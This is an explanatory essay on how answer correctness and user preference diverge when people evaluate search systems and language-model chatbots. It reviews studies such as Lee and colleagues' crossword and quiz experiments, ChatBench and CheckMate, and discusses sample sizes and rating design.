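# Answer correctness and user preference in interactive question answering

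## What correctness and preference measure, and how an experiment separates them

In interactive question answering, a person can query a system repeatedly, rephrasing and following up before settling on an answer. People have long done this with search engines, and they now do it with chatbots built on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. Evaluators of these systems collect evidence on whether the answers are right and whether users like them, and the two can disagree.

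In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) let people solve crosswords with help from a chat window connected to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. One person asked which two vice presidents had resigned from office, and the model named Spiro Agnew and Richard Nixon. Agnew did resign the vice presidency, in 1973, but Nixon resigned as president. The other vice president to resign was John C. Calhoun, in 1832. Still, the model's answer reads well, gives two names, as the question asked, and includes a man whom many people associate with resigning. A user who saw it beside a clumsier reply naming Agnew and Calhoun could easily prefer the wrong answer.

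Asking again might not have helped. The same model answered Richard Nixon to a similar question in the singular, about which vice president resigned. One crossword solver reported learning to confirm responses by asking the same thing several times in different ways, which is sensible but would have produced the same error twice here. Lee and colleagues point out that the constraints of the crossword grid may help solvers spot a wrong suggestion, but someone who asks out of curiosity has no grid to check against.

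### What counts as correct and what counts as preferred

An answer is correct when it matches an answer key, passes a test, or is judged right by experts who had time to check it. A key suits questions with short, settled answers. Lee and colleagues, for example, built a quiz task with questions from MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a large set of multiple-choice questions. One question is what percentage of people believed, before Nixon resigned, that he should be removed from office, and the options are 79, 98, 33 and 57 percent. Tests suit computer programs, because the researcher can run the code and check whether it gives the required output, though a program can pass every test and still fail on the next input. Proofs and long explanations usually need experts, who need enough time to check the reasoning. An expert who has one minute for a page of mathematics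 has to go by how it reads, as an ordinary user does.

In interactive question answering, both the system's answer and the user's final answer can be scored. A quiz taker may paste in the Nixon question verbatim, ask whether the figure was 79 percent, or type a few words about Nixon's approval rating after Watergate, and then weigh the output against what they already know. Some users will reject a false statement and answer correctly, while others will misread a true one. The system's own score and the score users get with its help are therefore separate quantities, though both are called accuracy.

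Preference covers what users choose, rate higher, rank higher or say they would use again. These measures are not interchangeable. A choice between two answers forces the user to trade one quality against another, but it does not record how strong the preference is. Ratings do record strength, but people use the scale differently, so one person may give a four out of five where another would give a three. A user who gives both answers a four has expressed no preference between them. Ranking extends the choice to several answers, but it also does not record the size of the gaps. Willingness to reuse concerns the system over a whole session, so one bad answer may have little effect if the session was generally pleasant. Lee and colleagues asked people about their willingness to reuse a chatbot, on a five-point scale, right after a social conversation with it.

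Perceived helpfulness is a user's rating of how much the system helped, not a measure of how much it improved the user's answers. Lee and colleagues asked quiz takers how helpful it was to have the assistant compared with not having it. Users can't judge this from experience for any single question, because they haven't answered the same question both with and without the assistant. They have to guess, and a fluent but wrong answer may well raise their guess. Preference and correctness diverge when the answer or system that users prefer is not the more correct one.

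It also matters who judges. Lee and colleagues separate first-person judgments, made by the person who used the system, from third-party judgments, made by people or automatic measures outside the interaction. The user knows what they wanted to find out, how many attempts it took and how annoying the attempts were. An outside rater sees finished text, often beside a rival answer, and doesn't need either answer. Users and outside raters can each judge correctness and express a preference. Lee and colleagues mention readers who dislike a certain kind of story but still think it is good.

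Some designs fall in between. Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010), in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, showed 296 paid online workers pairs of search result lists and asked them to imagine they were searching for the topic themselves. The workers stated a preference, but they had not needed the information and did not use it afterwards.

### A model of a single choice

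A small model, meant purely as an illustration, makes it easier to see what a researcher can infer from a choice between answers. Suppose that a user compares two answers and exactly one is correct. The chance that the user picks it is

P = rq + (1 − r)b

Here r is recognition, the chance that the user notices which of the two answers is wrong. The chance that a user who has noticed the error chooses the correct answer is q, which represents valuation, the weight the user then gives to correctness. The chance that a user who hasn't noticed the error chooses the correct answer, going by length, tone, layout or luck, is b.

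Two groups of users can choose the correct answer equally often for different reasons. Users in the first group notice the error 40% of the time (r = 0.4). When they notice it, they choose the correct answer 90% of the time (q = 0.9). When they don't, they choose it only 40% of the time (b = 0.4) because the wrong answer reads better. Their overall probability of choosing the correct answer is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60. Users in the second group notice every error (r = 1) but still choose the correct answer only 60% of the time (q = 0.6), perhaps because the wrong one is friendlier or shorter. Their overall probability is also 0.60. An experimenter who has only the choices cannot tell whether users missed the error or did not mind it. This difference affects how to improve the results, because source links or warnings could help users who miss errors but would do little for users who already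 notice them and don't mind.

The model leaves out a good deal, including users who only half-suspect an error. Some users suspect the correct answer instead of the wrong one, and the model counts them in b. For example, a user who has never heard of Calhoun may think his name is the mistake. The value of q can also vary for the same person, depending on what else the wrong answer offers. People may forgive a wrong date in a well-organised summary but not when the date was all they asked for.

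### Comparison conditions

A comparison condition is a version of the experiment that differs in one respect, so that the researcher can measure the effect of that difference. The formula gives the effect that a few such conditions would have on the two imaginary groups of users.

| Condition | Users who often miss the error (r = 0.4, q = 0.9, b = 0.4) | Users who see it and often do not mind (r = 1, q = 0.6) |
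|---|---|---|
| Ordinary choice, error undisclosed | 60% correct | 60% correct |
| Experimenter discloses the error | 90% | 60% |
| Pay makes everyone who sees the error choose the correct answer | 64% | 100% |
| Answers alike in everything but truth | 70% | 100% |

The row on pay assumes that money changes q but not r. The row on matched answers assumes that a user who sees the error has no reason left to choose the wrong answer (q = 1) and that a user who does not see it picks at random (b = 0.5).

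Disclosure is the most direct of these. An error is disclosed when the experimenter tells participants which answer or statement is false, and undisclosed when they have to find out for themselves. Disclosure sets r to 1, so the share who choose the correct answer equals q. With an estimate of b as well, we can calculate recognition as r = (P − b)/(q − b). For the users who often miss errors, this gives (0.60 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40) = 0.4. Pairs of correct answers that differ only in style can provide the estimate of b. However, disclosure also shows participants what the experiment is about, and some will pick the true answer to look sensible, so experiments with labelled falsehoods probably overestimate q.

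To match two answers, the experimenter keeps length, tone, format and stated confidence the same and changes one statement from true to false. Differences in presentation then can't explain why users chose or rejected the correct answer. If everyone who sees the error avoids the answer containing it, the formula reduces to P = r + (1 − r)/2, so r = 2P − 1. A 60% share for the correct answer would then mean that only 20% of users had recognised the error. Good matching is hard because some errors affect the text around them. A writer can change 1832 to 1842 without changing anything else, but a false step in a proof tends to need other false steps around it, and readers may notice that the proof is awkward but miss the error.

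Neither of these methods shows whether the system helped the user. To measure that, the experiment also needs answers from people working without the system. Lee and colleagues had each quiz taker answer half the questions with a language model and half without. This comparison accounts for what users already know. A person who scores 70% with help and would have scored 70% alone has gained nothing, however highly they rate the assistant. Lee and colleagues told participants not to use search engines, so their baseline is what people know or can guess unaided, but few people with a phone answer questions that way. A baseline that allows ordinary search is harder to beat. In the 2012 paper *Human Question Answering Performance*, one person with a document search system and five minutes per question outscored the best automatic question answering system by 27%.

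Blinding prevents participants from preferring an answer because it comes from a more famous model. In an arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers and vote for one, the models are anonymous. Lin, Quan and colleagues (2003) measured the effect of source labels in *What Makes a Good Answer?* They gave 32 students answers to eighteen obscure factual questions and randomly labelled each answer as coming from a trusted, biased or unknown source, without changing its text. Students accepted nearly 98% of the answers labelled as trusted and about 90% of the others. All the answers were correct, so the other labels raised the rate of mistaken rejections from about 2% to about 10%. In interviews, the students expressed surprise at how little they had cared about the source.

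Judges also need to be blind to which system produced the results they score. *User Adaptation* (Smith and Kantor, 2008) compared searchers on a standard search engine with searchers on two deliberately degraded ones, and the researcher who scored the sources they found did not know which engine had returned them.

Sanderson and colleagues randomized which list appeared on the left, because if the correct answer were always there, a habit of clicking left would look like good judgment. Randomizing turns that habit into noise, which still pulls results towards 50%, so they also set traps. In one comparison out of five, one of the two lists belonged to an entirely different topic. They discarded all answers from the 46 of 342 workers (13%) who failed a trap. If those 46 had stayed in and clicked at random, a true preference of 60% would have come out a little under 59%. Even a difference that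 small matters when the effect being measured is also small.

Finally, participants may choose a wrong answer because nothing depends on their choice, and paying them for correct decisions addresses this possibility. Smith and Kantor promised an extra $40 to the participant who found the most good sources and the fewest bad ones, whereas Sanderson and colleagues paid a flat eight cents for five comparisons. In the model, pay raises q, and it will probably raise r too, because people who stand to lose money check. A researcher who sees the correct share rise under pay therefore learns that users could do better, but not how much of the gain comes from q and how much from r. Offering the same pay to a group that already knows which answer is false would isolate the part that comes from q.

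### How many choices an experiment needs

All of these comparisons need numbers. Suppose the question is whether users pick the correct answer more often than a coin would, and the true share is 60%. By convention researchers accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that does not exist and want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it does. The usual formula gives

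n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.10]² ≈ 194

independent choices. For a true share of 55% the requirement rises to about 780, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

The figure of 194 assumes that the choices are independent. Most experiments ask each participant for several choices, and these are often correlated. For example, someone who likes long answers will tend to choose them repeatedly. The design effect, the factor by which this correlation increases the required sample size, is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of choices per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With five choices per person and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the experiment needs 194 × 2.2, or about 427 choices, from 86 people.

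Choices also cluster by question, which experimenters forget more easily. Suppose those 427 choices were spread over only six questions, about 71 to each. If choices on the same question correlate by as little as 0.05, the design effect from this source alone is about 4.5, and the 427 choices carry as much information as 95 independent ones. Adding participants would hardly help, so the experiment needs more questions.

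Comparing two conditions requires even more choices, because both shares are now uncertain. To distinguish a 60% share without disclosure from a 70% share with it, a researcher needs about 356 independent choices in each group, or 712 in total. Distinguishing the 60% and 90% shares in the table would take far fewer. A small experiment can therefore detect a large effect of disclosure, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that disclosure has no effect.

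### Early studies in information retrieval

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, faced this problem long before chatbots. Their standard method was batch evaluation, which runs a fixed list of queries through a system without users and compares the documents it returns with those assessors have marked as relevant. In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000) asked whether systems that scored better in batch runs also helped real searchers. On older topics from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared evaluations, they found a way of weighting search terms that beat the usual one by 81% in average precision. This measure rewards a system for putting relevant documents near the top of its list. Then 12 librarians and 12 graduate students searched six new TREC topics, three with each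 weighting, through the same interface.

The searchers had twenty minutes per topic to find as many instances of something as they could, such as countries that import Cuban sugar. Their documents covered 39% of the known instances with the better weighting and 33% with the usual one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.226) and came entirely from the sugar topic. Hersh and colleagues concluded that batch and user experiments do not give the same results, though they granted that six topics are few. That conclusion still looks too strong, because the batch advantage on the new topics had shrunk to 17.6%, almost the same as the searchers' 18.2%, and an experiment of this size was unlikely to confirm such a difference. The results for individual topics do support their conclusion, since the searchers gained nothing from the better weighting on the topic where it more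 than quadrupled the batch score.

Hersh and colleagues' questionnaires also provide evidence about recognition. Searchers who felt confident that they had found every instance had found more of them. Those who said a topic was familiar found fewer, and Hersh and colleagues wonder whether prior knowledge gave them a false sense of security.

The group extended the comparison to question answering in *Further Analysis of Whether Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results* (2000), at a TREC meeting where six research groups worked on eight fact-finding questions, according to NIST's *Proceedings* (2000). In *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*, Turpin and Hersh (2001) tested 24 users and again found no significant gain in questions answered with the better system. Smith and Kantor, who went back to those data, add that users of the weaker system answered the same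 proportion correctly but sent three times as many queries, so they made up for the weaker system by searching more. A user who tried both systems would have had good reason to prefer the better one, even though an answer key would have shown no benefit.

Smith and Kantor then produced the effect on purpose. Some of their 36 participants unknowingly received Google's results from rank 300 onwards in place of the top ones. These participants changed how they searched and did as well as those with normal results.

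Other experiments from those years found closer agreement. Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues (2008), in *The Good and the Bad System*, took 56 topics, picked the best and worst of three search engines for each, and had 56 students use both kinds without knowing which was which. With the better engine, students saved significantly more relevant documents per topic (3.37 against 2.21) and reported significantly higher satisfaction (2.34 against 2.04 on a four-point scale). Al-Maskari and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found no effect because they used too few topics and because people vary so much, which fits the arithmetic of clustered questions. Their own design made an effect easier to find, because choosing the best and worst engine for each topic produces a wider gap than any two real systems would show across all topics. Even so, satisfaction had a correlation of only 0.37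 with the number of relevant documents saved. Sanderson and colleagues, using side-by-side lists, also found that people tended to prefer the systems with better batch scores.

Lin and colleagues studied the answer itself rather than lists of documents. They held correctness fixed by using a system that answered every test question correctly from an encyclopedia, and varied how much surrounding text came with the answer: none, a sentence, a paragraph or the whole document. Students liked the paragraph best and the bare answer least. When they had several related questions to answer, they made fewer than half as many queries with the whole document as with the bare answer, but they were not significantly faster. Some explained that they did not trust the computer and wanted to check, so part of what they preferred was a way to recognise errors, even though the system made none in this experiment.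 TREC had meanwhile moved towards less surrounding text, from passages of up to 250 bytes to exact answers only.

Correctness and preference are both harder to measure for complex questions, which need more than a single fact in reply. Wu, Scholer and Turpin (2008), in *User preference choices for complex question answering*, compared users' side-by-side choices with the usual metrics, which score an answer by precision (the share of its content that is wanted) or recall (the share of the wanted content that it includes). Earlier work had found that users could reliably tell better lists of search results from worse ones. For answers to complex questions, Wu and colleagues reported a high level of disagreement between choices and metrics, in a two-page paper whose results they describe as initial. Users may have overlooked what an answer lacked, or noticed and not minded. The metrics may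 also have counted facts that nobody wanted in an answer's favor.

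## Quiz takers assisted by four language models

Lee and colleagues compared correctness and preference for language models, as earlier work had done for search engines. In their quiz study, 342 crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, each answered ten questions, five with a model's help, and then rated how helpful the model had been. The study produced a quiz score and a helpfulness rating for each of four models, making it an early test of whether people value the models that help them answer correctly.

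The questions came from a pool of thirty MMLU items, six each on global facts, nutrition, US foreign policy, college chemistry and miscellaneous topics. Three of the models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 that Lee and colleagues call TextDavinci, TextBabbage and Davinci, and the fourth was Jumbo, from AI21 Labs. TextDavinci and TextBabbage had gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on following requests, whereas Davinci and Jumbo mostly continued whatever text they received. One worker using Davinci found that typing "cancer is caused by" worked better than asking what causes cancer. The model received only what the worker typed, so it did not have the answer options unless the worker copied them in.

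Each worker used only one model and rated how helpful they found it, so we can infer a preference between models only by comparing ratings from different groups of workers.

### Accuracy and rated helpfulness in the quiz

The table gives accuracy on the questions for which workers had a model available. Workers consulted the model on 86% of these questions. The ± figures are standard errors, which indicate how much a result would typically vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with other participants.

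| Model | Accuracy with help (%) | Rated helpfulness (1–5) | Rated fluency (1–5) | Queries per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 69 ± 2.2 | 4.60 ± 0.07 | 4.35 | 1.78 |
| Jumbo | 54 ± 2.9 | 3.26 ± 0.14 | 3.17 | 2.32 |
| TextBabbage | 52 ± 2.8 | 3.84 ± 0.12 | 3.84 | 2.57 |
| Davinci | 48 ± 2.7 | 3.52 ± 0.13 | 3.22 | 2.66 |

TextDavinci comes first on both measures by a wide margin, but the other three change places. Jumbo is second for accuracy and last for helpfulness, while TextBabbage moves up from third to second and Davinci from fourth to third. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree, from −1 when one reverses the other to 1 when they match. With d for the difference between a model's two ranks and n for the number of models,

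rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 6(0 + 4 + 1 + 1) / (4 × 15) = 0.4

A rank correlation of 0.4 is hardly evidence of anything here, because 9 of the 24 possible orders of four models agree with any given order at least that well. The Pearson correlation, which also uses the size of the gaps between models, is 0.85 on the same figures, but nearly all of that is due to TextDavinci's lead. Without TextDavinci, it is about −0.3, so the results could be quoted selectively to support either the claim that people like accurate models or the opposite.

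The accuracy differences among the lower three are too small to rank them reliably. Jumbo's users beat TextBabbage's by 2 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(2.9² + 2.8²), or about 4 points. Even the 6-point difference between Jumbo and Davinci is only one and a half standard errors. In Lee and colleagues' significance tests, TextDavinci differed significantly in accuracy from each of the other three, which did not differ significantly from one another. Detecting a true difference between 52% and 48% with 80% power would require about 2,450 independent answers per model. If the workers were split evenly, this study had about 430 per model, all to the same thirty questions.

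The helpfulness ratings separate the models better. TextBabbage leads Jumbo by 0.58 points, about three standard errors, so workers probably found it more helpful, but we can't tell which model led to more correct answers. Workers may have preferred the less accurate model, or the two may have been about equally accurate and TextBabbage nicer to use.

The other columns suggest that users liked fluent writing. Workers were instructed to judge helpfulness "independent of its fluency", yet the models rank in the same order on both. The number of queries and the time spent per question follow accuracy instead, with the fewest queries for the model whose users scored highest. With only four models, each of these matches has a 1 in 24 chance of arising by luck, and Davinci and Jumbo are almost level on fluency, so I would not conclude much from the pattern alone.

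### The crossword study

In the crossword experiment, 350 workers each spent at least half an hour on one of five puzzles, with help from one of the same four models. Lee and colleagues scored the letters the workers filled in.

| Model | Correct letters (%) | Rated helpfulness (1–5) | Rated fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 63 ± 2.9 | 3.14 ± 0.12 | 3.65 |
| Jumbo | 56 ± 2.8 | 2.20 ± 0.10 | 2.30 |
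| Davinci | 55 ± 3.5 | 1.92 ± 0.10 | 2.26 |
| TextBabbage | 47 ± 3.3 | 2.27 ± 0.14 | 3.14 |

TextBabbage's users had the lowest accuracy but gave their model the second-highest helpfulness rating. The rank correlation is again 0.4. TextBabbage's rating was 0.07 points higher than Jumbo's, which is well within the error. Its rating was 0.35 points higher than Davinci's and its users' accuracy was 8 percentage points lower, but only the rating difference reaches two standard errors. In the published tests for accuracy, only TextDavinci and TextBabbage differ significantly.

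Results for individual puzzles are better evidence that helpfulness ratings and correctness diverge. Workers rated TextDavinci the most helpful model on all five puzzles, but its users filled in significantly more correct letters on only one. On a puzzle labelled NYT-1, they did significantly worse, and TextBabbage's users also did worse. This is limited evidence, because it comes from one puzzle out of five and the 350 workers were spread over twenty combinations of puzzle and model, with about 17 in each. The study also had no unassisted solvers, so it can't show that TextDavinci's users would have done better alone.

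Results also varied by type of clue. TextDavinci's users solved 78% of clues about factual knowledge, against about 60% for users of the other models. On wordplay clues, TextDavinci's users solved 42% and Jumbo's users solved 43%. A puzzle with mostly wordplay clues would therefore remove most of TextDavinci's advantage, though that alone wouldn't put its users behind.

Lee and colleagues suggest fluent misinformation as an explanation. Instruction-tuned models can produce confident, well-written falsehoods, which users may mistake for help. When a solver asked who won the 2018 World Cup, TextBabbage answered the United States, which had not qualified. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Testing it would require varying fluency while keeping accuracy fixed, or at least asking solvers which answers they had believed.

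The survey fits the part about fluency, since the order for fluency again matches the order for helpfulness, but it doesn't show that solvers were fooled. Some stopped consulting the model after it gave wrong answers, so they had noticed at least some errors. Others may have noticed errors and still rated the model well because it was easy to use. Solvers rated TextBabbage 3.78 for ease, against 3.32 for Davinci and 3.08 for Jumbo. The crossword data therefore can't show whether solvers missed errors or noticed them but cared little about correctness.

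### Do people prefer accurate models in question answering?

Lee and colleagues conclude from the crosswords that perceived helpfulness "is not necessarily reflected in the overall interaction accuracy". Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *IQA-EVAL*, object to applying this conclusion to question answering. They describe it as a conclusion about several tasks, including summarization, social dialogue and question answering, and reply that the quiz results show that people preferred accurate models.

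They are right that the quiz and the crosswords should be kept separate, though the remark is in the crossword section and concerns the crosswords, not the quiz. Lee and colleagues report a related mismatch in summarization. Workers who edited model-written summaries of news articles found TextDavinci's the most helpful, but outside judges found 89% of TextBabbage's summaries consistent with the article and only 65% of TextDavinci's. TextBabbage copied much longer passages from the articles, which keeps a summary faithful but doesn't necessarily make it a good draft.

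The quiz figures support a narrower claim than Li and colleagues make. The most accurate model also received the highest ratings from its users, and it led by a wide margin on both measures. Among the other three models, the data do not show that ratings rise with accuracy. When Li and colleagues reprint the human scores, they include only TextDavinci, TextBabbage and Davinci, which happen to rank in the same order on both measures. They leave out Jumbo, which breaks that order and lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.4 when included.

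The quiz also doesn't support the opposite claim, that people preferred less accurate models, because the accuracy differences among the lower three are so uncertain. I think it shows that a 15-point advantage in accuracy went with much better ratings, but the study was too small to show what happens when the advantage is 2 or 6 points. TextDavinci's win doesn't prove that workers were rewarding accuracy, because it was also the most fluent model and the easiest to use.

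Li and colleagues also tested simulated users. One language model plays the quiz taker, asks a second model questions, chooses an answer and then rates the help it received. With GPT-4 as the user, the helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.65 with those of real workers. Li and colleagues report that the simulated users, like the human ones, prefer accurate models.

How well the ratings match accuracy depends on which model does the rating. On Natural Questions, a set of real queries that Wikipedia articles can answer, GPT-4 ranked the four assistants in the same order as the accuracy quiz takers achieved with their help. Claude 3 gave its highest rating, 4.90, to Llama 2, although quiz takers answered correctly 34% of the time with Llama 2 and 42% of the time with GPT-3.5, which it rated 4.86. Claude 3's ratings span only 0.06 points, so it barely distinguished between the assistants.

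A more serious problem is that the rating prompt Li and colleagues print includes the correct answer to every question, which the human quiz takers did not have. A rater with the answers can mark an assistant down for an error that a person would have missed, so agreement between these ratings and accuracy is weak evidence of what users recognise. Rating with the answers is closer to the condition in which an experimenter discloses the error.

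### The model's accuracy and the user's accuracy

Any claim that accuracy and user ratings diverge also depends on whether accuracy means the model's own score or its users' score, because the two may rank models differently. Lee and colleagues found that in nutrition, TextBabbage scored lowest of the four models by itself, but its users tied with TextDavinci's for the highest score. That comparison covers only six questions.

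Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, made the comparison on a larger scale, with 396 MMLU questions and two more recent models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. In their main study, 650 online workers each answered three questions alone and nine with one of the models, and earned ten cents for each correct answer. Some workers could use the chatbot immediately, while others had to try each question themselves first.

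Chang and colleagues also tested each model without a user, fifty times per question. Leaderboard tests often require a single-letter reply, which prevents the model from working through a problem in writing. Chang and colleagues therefore added a version in which the model received the question and options and answered freely, and GPT-4o extracted its choice. On average, scores from the single-letter test (with worked examples) differed from users' scores by 21 percentage points, and scores from free answers differed by 10. Lee and colleagues had used single letters, so part of the contrast they found between models alone and models with users may come from the test format.

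The next table uses the free-answer scores and the results for workers who could go straight to the chatbot. The two figures for people alone come from the groups assigned to GPT-4o and Llama, respectively.

| Subject (% correct) | People alone | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78, 81 | 99 | 92 | 88 | 86 |
| High school mathematics | 41, 45 | 85 | 70 | 64 | 62 |
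| College mathematics | 28, 40 | 73 | 52 | 41 | 46 |
| Conceptual physics | 55, 46 | 97 | 84 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 73, 79 | 72 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

GPT-4o and Llama scored 25 percentage points apart on average when they answered alone. With users, the gap shrank to 9 points, and to 5 among workers who had tried the question first. GPT-4o's users lost much of its advantage in mathematics and physics, while Llama's users did about as well as the model and sometimes better. On moral scenarios, Llama's users scored 23 points higher than Llama alone, but people without any help did at least as well as those users.

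The model's score also poorly predicted how well people using it did on individual questions. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy when answering alone and the accuracy of people using it was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that the correlation would have been around 0.9 if the two had differed only by sampling noise. The model's accuracy had a correlation of only about 0.26 with the improvement over unassisted people, which is closer to what people judge when they rate helpfulness.

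Much of the loss occurred before users had a correct answer to judge. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which a user answered wrongly although GPT-4o alone had been right in all fifty trials. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Users often asked a related but different question or left out a number the model needed. Those who were given the correct answer but chose another may have failed to recognize it as correct, but carelessness or misplaced confidence could also explain their choice.

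Users also caught some errors. They sometimes chose the correct option even though the model never provided it, more often with Llama. People who tried a question first corrected 54% of their wrong answers with a model's help, but changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

These figures change what would count as a divergence between correctness and preference. If users rated Llama almost as helpful as GPT-4o, they would seem indifferent to correctness given the 25-point difference between the models alone, but their ratings would look about right given the difference of 5 to 9 points in their own results. Since a helpfulness rating concerns what the system did for the user, I would compare it with the user's accuracy, and ideally with the improvement over working alone. When users choose between two displayed answers, I would compare their choice with the correctness of those particular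 answers. A benchmark score can't establish that, because the answers depend on what the user typed.

Chang and colleagues asked workers to say in their own words whether the chatbot had helped and whether they had seen it make mistakes, but did not collect numerical ratings. Their study therefore can't show whether perceived helpfulness followed the smaller gap or the larger one.

### Later models and a later test

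The four models in the original quiz are obsolete, so their absolute scores have little bearing on current systems. Lee and colleagues speculated that models built for chat might have narrowed the difference between how models perform alone and how they perform with users. Some of the differences between models have also disappeared. In 2022, a user could tell Davinci from TextDavinci by its clumsier replies. Li and colleagues tested five newer models on ambiguous questions. A simulated user gave four of them nearly identical fluency ratings, from 4.94 to 4.97, but accuracy with their help ranged from 52% to 72%. If human users perceive fluency in the same way, writing quality has become a weaker clue to which model is right.

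A later experiment measured both users' preferences and their success, but for plans rather than answers. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people work on 300 multi-step mathematics and trivia questions. For each question, language models wrote two plans that gave instructions but not the answer. Participants chose the plan they expected to help them more, then received one of the two at random. They had three minutes and could use a calculator or a web search tool.

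This design separates preference from success well, because the plan a person liked did not affect which plan they used. Balepur and colleagues combined first-attempt accuracy and speed into one measure of how much a plan helped, adjusted for the skill of the people who used it. Users' preferences matched the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People favored short plans and plans that repeated words from the question, but neither feature predicted success.

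Noise in the measure of success may explain part of that low figure. The 600 plans received 4,388 attempts, or about seven each. Suppose that one plan truly leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and its rival 60%. After seven attempts each, the better plan would have more correct answers only about 71% of the time, and the two would tie about 16% of the time. Even a judge who always chose the better plan would therefore sometimes appear to be wrong. Speed adds information that this calculation leaves out, but some noise would remain.

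The comparison within users is less affected by this problem because it pools attempts across many plans. People were about as accurate and as fast with plans they had chosen as with plans they had rejected, so they were not choosing the plans that suited them personally. They chose before trying either plan, so this is evidence about what looks helpful in advance. The 2022 quiz takers rated a model they had just used, so they may have been better informed.

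Balepur and colleagues also examined 129 cases in which users preferred the less helpful plan. They infer that people missed unexpected flaws, liked steps that only looked useful and avoided unfamiliar methods. When they reviewed 100 failed attempts by people and by a language model, they found that the plan's steps were often valid but carried out badly. A correct plan can therefore still be hard to follow, and users may have trouble foreseeing this when they choose between two plans.

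## Mathematicians and programmers judging answers in their own field

The crowd workers in the 2022 quiz judged chatbots on nutrition, chemistry and foreign policy using only what they already knew. People who know a subject well should notice more errors, which means higher recognition (r) in the model of a single choice. Valuation (q) need not change, because a mathematician who spots a slip in a proof may still want the proof for its main idea. If preference diverges from correctness mostly because people miss errors, experts' preferences should diverge less.

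### Mathematicians rating replies about proofs

In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built a website called CheckMate, where people worked on a proof with a chatbot and then rated every reply. In April 2023 they recruited unpaid volunteers, from undergraduates to professors, mainly through university mailing lists and an online forum for formal mathematics. Each volunteer picked one of six undergraduate topics, such as linear algebra or number theory, and tried to prove a different theorem with each of three OpenAI models: InstructGPT, ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. The site hid the models' names and shuffled their order.

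The resulting dataset, MathConverse, holds 261 rated interactions from 25 entries. Collins and colleagues stored no identifiers, so one person may have made several entries.

Volunteers rated each reply from 0 to 6 for both correctness and helpfulness. For correctness, 2 means several critical errors, 4 means mostly correct with minor errors, and 6 means completely correct. A correctness rating of 0 means the reply contained no mathematics, and Collins and colleagues left those replies out of the correlation. For helpfulness, 0 means actively harmful, 3 means unlikely to help or hurt, and 6 means definitely helpful.

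The mathematicians' ratings of correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.83, so a straight line predicting helpfulness from correctness would account for about 69% of the variation. The quiz study's correlation was similar, at 0.85, but it came from the averages of four models and depended on one of them. The mathematicians' figure comes from individual replies, so it is far better evidence that people find answers helpful when they believe them to be correct. The volunteers also preferred the models built for chat, and nobody ranked GPT-4 last.

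### Correct but unhelpful, wrong but helpful

One volunteer asked GPT-4 how to find "such polynomial". The model listed four general steps, from determining the degree to writing the polynomial in standard form, and offered more help if the user supplied details. The advice is sound but doesn't help the user find the polynomial. Collins and colleagues give this as an example of an overly verbose reply, the kind that can earn a 6 for correctness and a 3 for helpfulness. A one-sentence version would have been quicker to read but no more useful, so length is probably not the main fault. The models also received only what users typed, and some volunteers didn't realise that this left out the theorem they were trying to prove.

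Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and co-author, saw a clearer example of verbosity in his own sessions with GPT-4. When he asked for a graph with eight vertices, each joined to three others, the model would typically list every vertex's neighbours and add each time that there were three. Another participant asked what a B-algebra was and got a mostly correct definition of a different notion from the one in the problem.

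The opposite exception is a GPT-4 reply rated 2 for correctness and 4 for helpfulness. It was full of errors, but it had the structure of a correct proof and named the Rank-Nullity Theorem. The theorem is that, for a linear map, the dimension of the output plus the dimension of what the map sends to zero equals the dimension of the space it starts from. A student who kept the theorem and the outline but discarded the details would have a good start.

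The user who gave that rating had noticed the errors, so fluent text hadn't fooled them. They had found something worth keeping in a bad proof, but scoring proofs only as right or wrong would make their rating look like a lapse of judgment.

The wording of the helpfulness question slightly complicates this. Participants rated how much the reply would help "someone" solve the problem, and those who already knew the solution were told to imagine seeing the problem for the first time as an undergraduate. A professor who gave a 4 was therefore predicting how much the reply would help a student, who might not be able to separate the theorem from the errors around it.

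Averages by topic show a similar split between correctness and helpfulness. In number theory, InstructGPT and GPT-4 received almost the same mean rating for correctness (3.16 and 3.15), but GPT-4 scored 3.54 for helpfulness and InstructGPT only 2.21. Volunteers tried only five number theory problems with each model, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### When the same person gives both ratings

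The correlation of 0.83 is between helpfulness and perceived correctness, because the same person gave both ratings. Someone who misses an error will probably rate the reply as both correct and helpful, which strengthens the correlation even though the user was pleased by a wrong answer.

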